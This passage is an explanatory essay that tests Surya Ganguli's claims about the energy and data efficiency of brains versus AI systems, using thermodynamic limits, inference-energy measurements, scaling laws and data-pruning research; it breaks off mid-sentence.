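# Surya Ganguli on the energy and data efficiency of brains and AI

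## The 20-watt comparison and what it measures

Surya Ganguli is an associate professor of applied physics at Stanford University and an associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He did his doctorate in string theory and now works on neuroscience and machine learning together. According to Morrison's *Mind in the mirror*, a 2015 idea of his became the foundation of diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. For about ten years he has argued in public that AI is badly inefficient. The human brain runs on about 20 watts while large AI systems draw millions of watts, and the brain learns from far less data. He concludes that engineers settled on wasteful ways to compute and train, and that physics and neuroscience can suggest better ones.

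A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Energy is that rate multiplied by time, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours (Wh) every hour and 480 Wh a day. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Megawatt-hours and gigawatt-hours are the matching units of energy. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Developers train a model by setting its internal numbers from data, over weeks or months before release. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which the large services do billions of times a day.

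### Ten years of one comparison

Lahiri, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2016) first made the comparison at the start of *A universal tradeoff between power, precision and speed in physical communication*, a physics paper that proves an inequality between the three quantities in its title. They noted that the brain recognises complex objects in 150 milliseconds on less than 20 watts, while supercomputers "operate in the megawatt range, and cannot yet rival general human performance". Ganguli repeated the comparison in December 2018, in Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, and added a line he has used ever since, that "we are all literally dimmer than light bulbs". He blamed the difference on digital computing, which has to flip every bit quickly and reliably.

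Ganguli later compared the brain with AI instead of supercomputers. In *Neuroscience and AI*, a Stanford podcast episode from before October 2024, he told Weiler that AI uses "megawatts of power" and put the gap at six to seven orders of magnitude. At HAI's fifth-anniversary conference, he called for people to "rethink the entire stack from electrons to algorithms"; the phrase is the headline of a June 2024 press report in Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Energy, Environment*. Ganguli (2024) gave a specific figure that October in *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, a talk at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco. He said that training a large model can consume as much as 10 million watts, and mentioned talk of nuclear power for billion-watt data centres.

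Ganguli has since given two other versions of the comparison. In a summit speech on 19 February, he said that "modern AI can consume 10 million watts", according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026). In his *Dædalus* essay, *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), he again gave a figure for training, "tens of megawatts, about six orders of magnitude more" than the brain.

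Ganguli still uses the 20 watts and the light bulb, and still blames digital computation, but the machine he compares with the brain has changed from a supercomputer to a training run. In 2016 the machine used more power than the brain and also did less, so there was no need to compare how much work each did per joule. That comparison is now necessary because today's models do much of the same work as people. The keynote wording is the least precise. Ten million watts for a training run is a definite quantity, but ten million watts for "modern AI" could equally describe a small data centre answering thousands of people at once.

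### From watts to watt-hours

The TEDAI figure gives a ratio of

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{20 \text{ W}} = 500{,}000,$$

a little under six orders of magnitude. At 20 MW, the low end of "tens of megawatts", the ratio is exactly a million. If anything Ganguli's numbers are now too small. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, charts the largest training run to date at over 100 MW as of August 2026, or more than five million brains. The underlying data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources AI consumes. Its researchers find that the power behind a frontier training run has more than doubled every year, and they forecast runs of 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

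But the ratio of powers doesn't account for time, and a brain takes decades to educate while a training run lasts months. A hypothetical run that draws 10 MW for 100 days uses 24 GWh. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 MWh in its first 20 years. The ratio of energies is therefore about 7,000, which is still large but about seventy times smaller than the ratio of powers.

Real training runs now use far more energy than the one in the illustration. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh to train Grok 4, its model of July 2025, enough to run about 88,000 brains for 20 years. This estimate covers only the final version of the model. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research computing at three developers, including OpenAI; experiments and abandoned models used the rest.

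Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thinks this comparison underestimates the energy humans use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said at a summit in India in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He was counting 20 years of food and the 100 billion people whose lives and deaths produced modern humans. A whole body runs on roughly 100 watts, or about 17.5 MWh over 20 years, so Grok 4's training took as much energy as the upbringing of nearly 18,000 people instead of 88,000. Including the 100 billion ancestors doesn't help his case much, because they and their descendants also produced the text that language models train on, so the energy they used belongs on both sides of the comparison.

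AI does benefit from copying, because a developer can train a model once and serve it to everybody, while a person's education serves only that person. Divided among 88,000 users, the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 comes to as much energy per user as a brain uses in 20 years. Divided among 100 million, it comes to 3.1 kWh each, which a brain uses in about six and a half days. Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, less than a brain uses in two minutes. That estimate already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

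### Energy per word

The main objection to Ganguli's comparison is that watts are the wrong unit. A bus burns more fuel per hour than a motorcycle but can use less per passenger. In *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory that otherwise favors brain-inspired engineering, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use per word. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute, so a brain using 20 joules a second uses about 6 joules per word. For the language models, Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements of energy per token (the word fragments that the models read and write) for 12 models running on Nvidia's H100 or B200-class chips, and counted two tokens to a word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than the brain.

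The calculation attributes all of the brain's power to speech, though the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp's defence is that none of this is optional, which seems right if the question is how much energy a brain needs to produce a word, but less so if the question is how efficiently neurons process language. The calculation also treats a spoken word and a generated one as equal work. As a check, Olin-Ammentorp makes a second estimate that doesn't involve language. Multiplying the number of synapses (100 trillion to a quadrillion) by an average firing rate of 0.7 per second, and dividing by 20 watts, gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in the comparison fall below even the lower figure, though some that use low-precision arithmetic reach or pass it. By this measure the brain is still more efficient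 than most of the chips, but by far less than six orders of magnitude.

The assumption that does the most work is batching. To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's stored numbers out of memory, and that costs about the same whether it serves one user or a hundred. With $b$ requests in a batch, the energy per token is roughly

$$E(b) = m + \frac{k}{b},$$

where $k$ is the cost of loading the model and $m$ the cost of the computation for each request. Large batches make $k/b$ small, and the chips look excellent. A brain has no such trick available and is efficient for a batch of one. The penalty for going without can be severe: in the measurements of *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a single agent working step by step used 63 times more energy per output token than a fully loaded server. (An agent here is a model that plans, runs tools and calls itself repeatedly to finish a job.)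 A penalty anywhere near that size could easily put the brain ahead again.

Chip benchmarks also leave out the rest of the data centre. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of inference energy, adjusts those estimates to include the server and cooling, and puts a short chat answer of 250 to 500 tokens at 0.34 Wh. At Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word, that is 5 to 10 joules per word, compared with 6 for the brain. So for ordinary chat, the two probably use about the same amount of energy per word.

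On learning, however, Olin-Ammentorp agrees with Ganguli. The review equates the energy a whole human body uses over 25 years, at 100 watts, with the energy used to train a model of 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Energy per finished task

Altman also argued that the right comparison is per task, between a person answering a question and a trained model answering it, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure. The evidence supports him for short answers. Bahi reports that Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in 2025. That figure includes whole servers, idle machines and cooling, and it falls to 0.10 Wh if only the active chips are counted. A brain uses 0.24 Wh in 43 seconds, and few people could research and write a decent paragraph in a minute. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference,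 efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large deployments of frontier models and found a median of 0.31 Wh, close to Google's figure.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a benchmark of open models on Nvidia's B200 chips, problem-solving responses used on average 25 times as much energy as conversational ones, partly because they were longer and partly because fewer long responses fit in a batch. Agents use even more energy. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from the coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, about 96 per cent of which were earlier context that the agent reread. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh of electricity, or 150 Wh per prompt.

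| Request | Energy | Running time of a 20 W brain on the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Bahi) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh (range 0.16–0.99) | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh (1.1–34) | 14 minutes |
| One prompt to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | 150 Wh (60–290) | 7.5 hours |
| Median coding-agent session (The Climate Brink) | 600 Wh (250–1,200) | 30 hours |

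The figures in the lower rows are much less certain than those in the upper rows. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. Hausfather's token counts are exact, but he had to infer the energy per token because Anthropic, which makes Claude, has not published it. He also describes himself as a heavy user. Another analyst he cites estimated 41 Wh for a median session.

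The table still allows a rough break-even estimate. An agent that uses 150 Wh on a prompt uses less energy than a brain if the job would have taken a person more than seven and a half hours. Counting the energy of the person's whole body lowers the break-even to an hour and a half. Some prompts to a coding agent replace far more work than that, but many don't, so Altman's "probably" holds for chat and remains open for agents. Failed attempts complicate the comparison further because they use energy too. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one storing its numbers in 8 bits and one in 4, on a database query about sales. The 4-bit version used less energy per token but more per completed query. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, describes the energy use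 of agents as largely unexplored and suggests energy per successful task as a better measure.

Ganguli once made a per-task comparison, telling Weiler that generating one image takes as much energy as fully charging a phone. He warned that he didn't have the numbers to hand. Bahi's central value for an image is 1.2 Wh, with a range up to 13 Wh, and Hausfather's figures imply about 12 Wh for a phone charge. Ganguli's claim holds at the top of Bahi's range but is about ten times too high for a typical image.

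### What the grid has to supply

Power is still the right unit for a utility, which has to meet demand at every moment, whatever the machines accomplish. Ganguli's point about gigawatt data centres is therefore his strongest, though his wording is out of date. In October 2024 there was "talk" of them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that by November 2026 the largest AI site, run for Anthropic by Amazon at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW of computing capacity, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Microsoft plans 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin by 2028. These are estimates of capacity, so actual draw may be lower, although they also leave out the power for cooling. A site of this size usually does many things at once, so dividing New Carlisle's capacity by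 20 watts to get 52 million brains shows its scale but not its efficiency.

Bahi calculates that every 24 Wh used per person per day, across a billion people, amounts to an average draw of one gigawatt. If each person requested one short chat answer per day, the draw would be only about 14 MW, but one coding-agent prompt each would need more than 6 GW. Total consumption therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that it can more than double if only a tenth of queries involve long reasoning.

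They also expect better models, software and chips to cut the energy per query by 8 to 20 times, and hope this will keep demand manageable. Hausfather doubts that it will. AI chips now perform about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, but total energy use still rose because cheaper computation led people to use more of it. According to Ostrovsky, AI already drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and American AI data centres alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, compared with about 160 GW for all eight billion human brains together.

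## Why Ganguli blames digital computation, and the limits he has derived

Ganguli attributes AI's high electricity use to engineers' decision, long before language models, to compute with bits. A digital chip splits a calculation into a huge number of intermediate steps, and at every step its transistors have to flip fast and almost never make a mistake. He argues that, under the laws of thermodynamics, greater speed and reliability both require more energy. Cells and brains avoid most of this energy use because their intermediate steps are slow and noisy, and only the final answer has to be good enough. In his *Dædalus* essay, Ganguli points out that molecules diffuse, synapses fail, and neurons work in milliseconds while graphics chips (GPUs) work in nanoseconds. His 2018 essay for Stanford HAI adds that a computer runs all its parts to one rigid clock, whereas the brain uses energy for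 speed only where it needs to be fast.

Parts of this argument are established physics. Others go further than the papers behind them.

### What thermodynamics charges for

Physicists count energy at this scale in units of kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, roughly the energy of a molecule's random jostling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least

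$$kT \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ J}$$

as heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the surroundings have to take up the lost distinction as disorder. The Landauer limit therefore applies to erasing information. A step that a machine could run backwards has no such minimum.

Ganguli's 2018 essay says that every fast and reliable bit flip uses energy, and cites Bennett's 1982 review, *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, which is a slightly awkward source for that claim. John von Neumann had said in 1949 that each elementary act of information must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, and Léon Brillouin later argued that the energy needed for a measurement rises with its reliability. Bennett rejects both as general laws, because a computer can in principle do any amount of reliable computation per kT of energy dissipated if it never discards information, meaning that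 each of its states can be reached from only one previous state.

Bennett describes two kinds of machine that would do this. In the first, hard balls bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors, and their paths carry out the calculation at full speed with no loss of energy. It wouldn't work in practice, because each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their positions and speeds, and after a few dozen collisions the paths are unpredictable. In the second, more realistic kind, a "Brownian" computer, random thermal motion jostles the parts backwards and forwards through the steps of a calculation, while a weak force makes them drift slightly in the right direction. The speed is proportional to the force, so the energy lost per step approaches zero as the machine slows down. The enzymes that copy genes are close to this kind of machine, and they dissipate 20 to 100 kT per step.

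Norton (2013), in *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible*, disputes Bennett's account of the Brownian machine. He compares the machine to a gas expanding uncontrolled into a vacuum, a textbook irreversible process. If he is right, the machine doesn't show that computation can be done with almost no energy. If Bennett is right instead, Ganguli's source supports him on speed but not on reliability.

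### Power, precision and speed

A machine that may take for ever isn't much use, and Ganguli's own theoretical work asks what a physical system must spend when it has a deadline. Lahiri and colleagues studied communication, which they regard as a prerequisite for more complex computation. An outside signal, such as a voltage or a chemical concentration, changes over time and pushes on a physical channel, such as a group of receptors on a cell. An observer looks at the channel once and estimates the signal's present value. The 2016 inequality is

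$$\text{precision} \times v^2 \le \frac{P}{kT\,\tau}$$

where

- precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate, assuming that the estimate is right on average;
- $v$ is the speed at which the signal changes;
- $P$ is the excess power, meaning the extra heat per second that the channel gives off because the signal is moving;
- $\tau$ is the channel's fastest relevant timescale, that is, the shortest settling time among the motions that the signal appreciably drives.

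The proof is based on friction. As the signal moves, the channel lags behind it, which dissipates a power equal to a friction coefficient times $v^2$. Lahiri and colleagues proved that this coefficient is at least $kT\tau$ times the Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly the channel's state depends on the signal. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical theorem in statistics, no unbiased estimate of the signal can have a precision greater than the Fisher information. So a channel that responds strongly enough to give a precise reading also has to rearrange itself more as the signal moves, which dissipates more power.

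At fixed precision, doubling the signal's speed quadruples the minimum power. For example, a signal might sweep through its whole range in a millisecond, in a channel with a settling time of 10 microseconds, while an observer tracks it to within 1 per cent of that range. The minimum power is then about 4 × 10^-16 watts, which amounts to an energy of about 100 kT for the sweep. At twice the speed, the power is four times higher but the sweep takes half as long, so the minimum energy doubles to 200 kT. The minimum energy per message is therefore proportional to speed, and it falls to zero for an infinitely slow signal, as in Bennett's Brownian computer.

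The inequality holds only for signals that change slowly compared with the channel's settling time. If $\omega$ is the highest frequency in the signal and $\tau_{\max}$ is the channel's longest settling time, $\omega\tau_{\max}$ has to be much less than 1, which excludes a transistor driven near its top speed. A faster channel can also increase precision without using more power. In one of the paper's examples, the signal moves a spring that pulls a particle through a thick fluid. Stiffening the spring makes the particle track the signal more closely and settle faster, with no change in power. Lahiri and colleagues don't calculate a minimum for a brain or a computer, and they point out that an experiment has to measure power, precision and speed together to determine how close an organism comes to the limit.

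### The energy cost of sensing

In *Universal energy-accuracy tradeoffs in nonequilibrium cellular sensing*, Harvey, Lahiri and Ganguli (2023) worked out the limits of one computation in much more detail. A cell measures the concentration of a chemical outside it with a receptor, a protein that catches passing molecules and releases them again. The higher the concentration, the more often a molecule binds, so the cell can estimate the concentration from the fraction of time the receptor is occupied. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated that the squared fractional error of this estimate is at least $2/N$, where $N$ is the mean number of binding events during the measurement. Their calculation assumes a receptor with two states that uses no energy, though physicists treated the result as a fundamental limit for over 30 years.

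Harvey and colleagues allowed the receptor to have many internal states and to spend energy $E$, in units of kT, during the measurement. The squared error then satisfies

$$\epsilon^2 \ge \frac{8}{E + 4N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{N}.$$

With no energy the first formula gives Berg and Purcell's $2/N$. The second takes over once $E$ reaches $4N$. For 100 binding events the numbers are:

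| Energy spent | Lowest error the bounds allow | Best receptor with up to ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 200 kT | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| 400 kT | 10% | 12.9% |
| 4,000 kT | 10% | 10.6% |

The last column comes from a formula that Harvey and colleagues fitted to their numerical results. The bounds stop falling at 400 kT, and no amount of energy can bring the error below 10 per cent. The error of the best receptors keeps falling slowly above 400 kT, but it is still slightly more than 10 per cent at 4,000 kT.

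A receptor that uses no energy can also reach an error of 10 per cent, after 200 binding events, so doubling the measurement time reduces the error as much as any amount of energy could. This illustrates Ganguli's point about slowness better than the examples he uses in his talks.

The best receptors are rings. A molecule binds, and the receptor passes through a series of bound states in order, then releases the molecule and returns to the start. The length of each bound period is noise, because it doesn't depend on the concentration. These periods vary widely in a two-state receptor, but in a ring with many short steps the random durations of the steps average out, which makes the periods nearly equal. This works only if the receptor keeps moving in one direction, which takes energy. Extra states therefore hardly help at low energy, while at high energy the best receptor is a ring with many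 states that moves almost entirely in one direction. In the numerical searches, which went up to ten states, the best rings did as well as receptors with every possible connection between states, provided the rates around the ring could differ.

### From receptors to "any chemical computer whatsoever"

The theorem covers only one task, estimating a single concentration, although Ganguli said in the February keynote transcribed by Digital Watch that his group had found the lowest error achievable by "any chemical computer whatsoever". The energy bound also assumes that binding is proportional to concentration, that the receptor has only one unbound state, and that every bound state sends a signal. The first two assumptions look fairly harmless, because Harvey and colleagues reach similar conclusions when binding follows a power of the concentration, and extra unbound states never reduced the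 error in their numerical searches.

A more serious restriction is that the energy bound applies to a "simple observer", which measures only the fraction of time that the receptor is occupied. An ideal observer, which records every binding and release, reaches the $1/N$ limit with a two-state receptor that uses no energy, so it faces no tradeoff between energy and accuracy. Harvey and colleagues reasonably doubt that a cell could keep such a record. But their $E$ isn't the total energy used for sensing, because it excludes the machinery that reads the receptor.

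Ganguli also told the audience that the optimal sensors "behave a lot like" G-protein coupled receptors, a large family of proteins that carry outside signals into cells. In his *Dædalus* essay, he says only that their structure is "reminiscent" of these receptors. The 2023 paper supports at most the weaker wording. Its introduction mentions G-protein coupled receptors as an example of receptors that cycle through several states and may use energy to do so, but the results and discussion don't compare them with the optimal rings. An earlier version with the same title, Harvey, Lahiri and Ganguli (2021), doesn't mention them in the main text. The resemblance is a reasonable hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to measure a real receptor's transition rates and energy use and calculate how far its error is from the optimum.

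### What a chip actually spends

The obvious objection to the bit-flip argument is that today's chips are far from the physical limits on which it relies. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, estimates that a GPU of 2021 made about 10^19 transistor switches a second on roughly 100 watts. That is about 10^-17 joules per switch (2,400 kT), or some 3,500 times the Landauer limit.

Moving data takes far more energy than switching. By Cannell's figures, a chip uses about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) to send one bit along one millimetre of wire. Fetching a bit from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3 × 10^-12 joules, which is the energy of 300,000 switches and a billion times the Landauer limit. If a network had as many connections as the brain, it would have about 10^15 bits to fetch. Reading them all once would take 3 kilojoules, and doing so 100 times a second would draw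 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them, so it doesn't have to move them. Lahiri and colleagues themselves call communication between processors an essential bottleneck for energy efficiency. Chips use this energy because they keep memory and arithmetic apart, and an analog computer built that way would use it too.

The Landauer limit ignores speed and reliability, so Ganguli could correctly object that it is the wrong floor. Brillouin's formula puts the energy for an error rate $\eta$ at $kT\ln(1/\eta)$, and Cannell uses the same relation for switches. A GPU making 10^19 switches a second needs an error rate of about 10^-25 to go twelve days between mistakes, which takes 58 kT per switch. That is 80 times the Landauer limit, but the actual chip uses about 40 times more than 58 kT. Because the formula is logarithmic, a switch that failed once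 in a hundred tries would still need 4.6 kT, about a twelfth as much. Reliability could therefore explain about one of the six orders of magnitude between chips and brains. Even this estimate is generous to Ganguli, because the formula gives the energy that holds a bit steady, and a machine could in principle recover most of that energy instead of turning it into heat.

Speed matters more. Cannell estimates that transistors running at the brain's 70 millivolts, instead of about 1 volt, could still switch millions of times a second. The energy needed to charge a wire or a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage, so each switch would take about 200 times less energy, before counting leakage. A designer would then need hundreds of times as many transistors to do the same work in the same time, which is close to what Ganguli recommends, slow and unreliable parts in "immense parallelism".

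But the thermodynamic argument compares a device with the same device running more slowly. It doesn't imply that a slow neuron must use less energy than a fast transistor, and per step the neuron uses far more. According to Bennett, a neuron dissipates about 10^11 kT each time it fires, as much as 40 million transistor switches at Cannell's figure. One firing does more than one switch, since it sends a signal to about a thousand synapses, but hardly 40 million times more. Bennett attributes the high dissipation of both neurons and the computers of his day to their macroscopic parts, which take a lot of energy to switch. The brain's 20 watts are enough for each neuron to fire only about once every two seconds. The brain seems to save energy more by firing rarely and keeping memory where it's needed than by using little energy per step.

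### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell thinks the comparison with kT understates the brain's efficiency, because the minimum should include the energy needed to send a signal along a wire. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass on the bit, and calculates that this takes about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, which would need about 1 watt at 10 bits a second. For the synapses, he assumes that each operation is as accurate as an 8-bit multiplication, which takes around 100,000 ions or electrons, and gets another 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is about a tenth of what the brain uses, so he thinks evolution has left little room for improvement, at least for a machine of that size doing ordinary, irreversible computation.

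He concludes from this that the pace of AI progress depends on how close the brain is to the physical limit of efficiency. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving a millionfold after AI had matched people, and progress could be explosive. If the brain is already close to the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and further progress will be slower. He also expects efficient AI to resemble a brain, with memory and processing in the same place.

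Both of Cannell's estimates depend on assumptions that are easy to change. The number of ions rises steeply with accuracy, and it would be 64 times smaller at 5 bits, which is about what the measurements he cites found for synapses in the hippocampus. A commenter objected to the wire model by pointing to ordinary network cable, which carries 10 gigabits a second over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. Counting traffic in both directions, the cable uses 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure. It is much thicker than an axon, so it couldn't replace one, but Cannell's figure evidently isn't a physical limit. Others pointed out that he had measured how efficiently the brain runs its own algorithms. A fast machine could use algorithms with thousands of sequential steps, which neurons are too slow to run, and some of those might need much less computation.

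Another critic accepted the numbers for the sake of argument and asked why they would matter. A server with human-level ability and a thousand times the brain's power consumption would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. The critic expected the world to run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. This seems right as a reply to the forecast, because an energy penalty that buyers can easily afford does little to slow AI down, and software can improve whether or not hardware does. Cannell largely agreed, but he thought efficiency would still matter a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and for the total number of machines. He calculated that the whole world's energy production would support only about 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each.

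## The data gap and what Ganguli says scaling misses

Ganguli makes a similar complaint about data. People are exposed to about 100 million words, Ganguli writes in his *Dædalus* essay, while a large language model trains on about 10 trillion, which would take a person 240,000 years to read. His 2024 talk had one trillion words and 24,000 years. Both versions assume the same reader, who gets through

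$$\frac{10^{13} \text{ words}}{240{,}000 \times 365 \text{ days}} \approx 114{,}000 \text{ words a day},$$

or about eight hours of reading every day at 240 words a minute.

His inputs are about right. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives about 100 million words for a child of 13 and about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's model Llama 3. That many tokens is somewhat fewer words, so 10 trillion is a fair round number. If anything, the 240,000 years is too low, because a child who meets 100 million words in 13 years gets only 21,000 a day, and would need 1.3 million years to get through 10 trillion. Ganguli was making such comparisons before large language models existed. In a 2018 essay for Stanford HAI, he calculated that a person would have to play 450 games of Go a day for 30 years to practise as much as the program AlphaGo Zero.

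### Evolution and the senses

The data gap remains large even if the brain's 500 million years of evolution count as training. In the 2024 talk, Ganguli argued that everything evolution passes on has to fit in DNA, which holds only about 700 megabytes, or 600 million words by his conversion. Adding the words a child hears brings the total to 700 million, which shrinks the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 14,000.

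The figure of 700 megabytes is about right for the genome's storage capacity (three billion base pairs at two bits each make 750). But capacity measures what evolution passed on, and the objection was about how much experience evolution needed to find it. Similarly, a language model with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up two gigabytes, whether it trained on a billion tokens or ten trillion. Ganguli is comparing the size of the genome with the size of a language model's training set. A like-for-like comparison would use the size of the model itself, and the two-gigabyte model is about three times as large as the genome.

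The genome can also contribute a lot despite its small size, because a good way of learning takes few bits to specify. In simulations by Ganguli's group, which he described in the February keynote transcribed by Digital Watch, robot bodies evolved over generations, and the later ones learned faster because their shapes were easier to control. Ganguli also suggests in his *Dædalus* essay that the brain's modular layout, which vertebrates have kept for 500 million years, helps it learn efficiently. A child's learning efficiency may therefore owe a lot to evolution, even though the genome is too small to pass down much specific knowledge.

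Children also see, touch and act, which a word count leaves out. Ganguli answers that it's unclear how watching more scenes and objects could have equipped "the collective human mind" to get from Newton to Einstein in ten generations. This seems right about general relativity, but it changes the subject from how a child learns language to how a civilisation does physics. A civilisation also has more data than one child. Its physicists had experiments as well as books, and a million readers with 100 million words each have had 100 trillion words between them, ten times as many as the model, even if much of that text overlaps.

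### Why a small exponent is expensive

Ganguli connects the models' appetite for text with scaling laws, regular relations between a model's error and its size, data or computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data is the bottleneck,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

where $L$ is the loss (how badly the model predicts the next token, on average), $D$ is the number of training tokens and $D_c$ is a fitted constant. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.095} \approx 0.80$, so it falls by about a fifth. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data.

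Ganguli calls this unsustainable, and for human text he has a good case. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet. Going from Llama 3's 15 trillion to 500 trillion would cut the loss by only 28 per cent, if the 2020 formula holds that far beyond the 23 billion tokens it was fitted on. But Kaplan also found that larger models reach the same loss from fewer examples, so scaling up the model is itself a way to improve data efficiency.

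### Bending the power law

In his talks, Ganguli says his group turned the power law into a much faster exponential, so that adding a few more data points could achieve as much as collecting ten times as many. The claim comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), a paper he co-wrote on data pruning, which means choosing a less redundant subset of a dataset to train on.

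The theory concerns a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs by which side of a boundary they fall on. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from the labels. A briefly trained probe first scores every example by its distance from the boundary, and those close to it count as hard. A new student then trains only on the examples kept. With random examples, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to their number, because each new example adds less information than the last. Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples helps at first, but the error eventually returns to the same power law. The error keeps falling exponentially or faster only if the fraction kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. Each kept example then continues to provide about 1.4 bits of new information.

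Keeping hard examples is the wrong strategy when data is scarce, because the student needs easy examples to learn roughly where the boundary is, and hard ones make it overfit. The difficulty scores also have to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, then even with plentiful data, keeping less than 24 per cent of the examples brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, that threshold rises to 46 per cent.

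Sorscher and colleagues tested the predictions on ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network, using three collections of labelled images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) and ImageNet (a thousand classes of photographs). Error fell faster than a power law in all three. A network first trained on a larger collection did as well with a tenth of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. But on ImageNet most of the scoring methods worked poorly, and the best could drop only about 20 per cent of the images without losing accuracy. One of the best methods was a new one that needs little computation and no labels, and scores an image by its distance from the nearest cluster of similar images.

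Dropping a fifth of the data reduces the amount needed by a factor of 1.25, while the gap is a factor of 100,000. The exponential scaling also applies only to the examples kept, and the pool they come from must keep growing. This kind of pruning shortens training, but it doesn't produce a learner that can learn from as little data as a child. Ganguli illustrated the idea in the keynote with "a billion random sentences", but the 2022 experiments used only images.

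### Pruning text

Later work has mostly found smaller gains, which depend on the computing budget. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples individually generally fail when they keep about 30 per cent of the data or less. Any exponential improvement would have to appear in that range, so if this is right, these methods can't beat the power law.

The best recent case for data selection in language models is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which ranks web documents by their similarity to the questions in standard benchmarks. Across more than 500 models, this method matched the results of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less computation, and those of a strong existing filter with 2.1 times less. The advantage over that filter stayed between 1.8 and 2.8 times as the computing budget grew a thousandfold, so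 the method seems to shift the scaling curve without changing its shape. Larger models did best with lighter filtering, which kept the top 3 per cent of the text at 10^20 arithmetic operations and the top 30 per cent at 10^23.

Mohri and colleagues tested an extreme case of this trend. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and trained models either on all of it or on the text that five standard filters kept. The strictest filter kept 2.1 per cent. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered pool after enough passes over it. Even documents with their words in random order improved the larger models after long training.

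For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one standard filter at about 10^30 operations. That is some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filtering still helps for now. Their filters also select for quality, which isn't quite the same as removing redundancy, and they didn't test curricula or synthetic text. Still, the result is awkward for Ganguli, because it concerns the situation that worries him, where data runs out before computing power does. A developer in that situation needs the text that a filter would discard. The perceptron theory supports the same conclusion, because its predictions depend on the number of examples per parameter, and a larger model has fewer.

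### Where the exponent comes from

Ganguli has also helped to explain why the exponent is small. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, a paper on which he is a senior author, predict it from two measurable properties of text:

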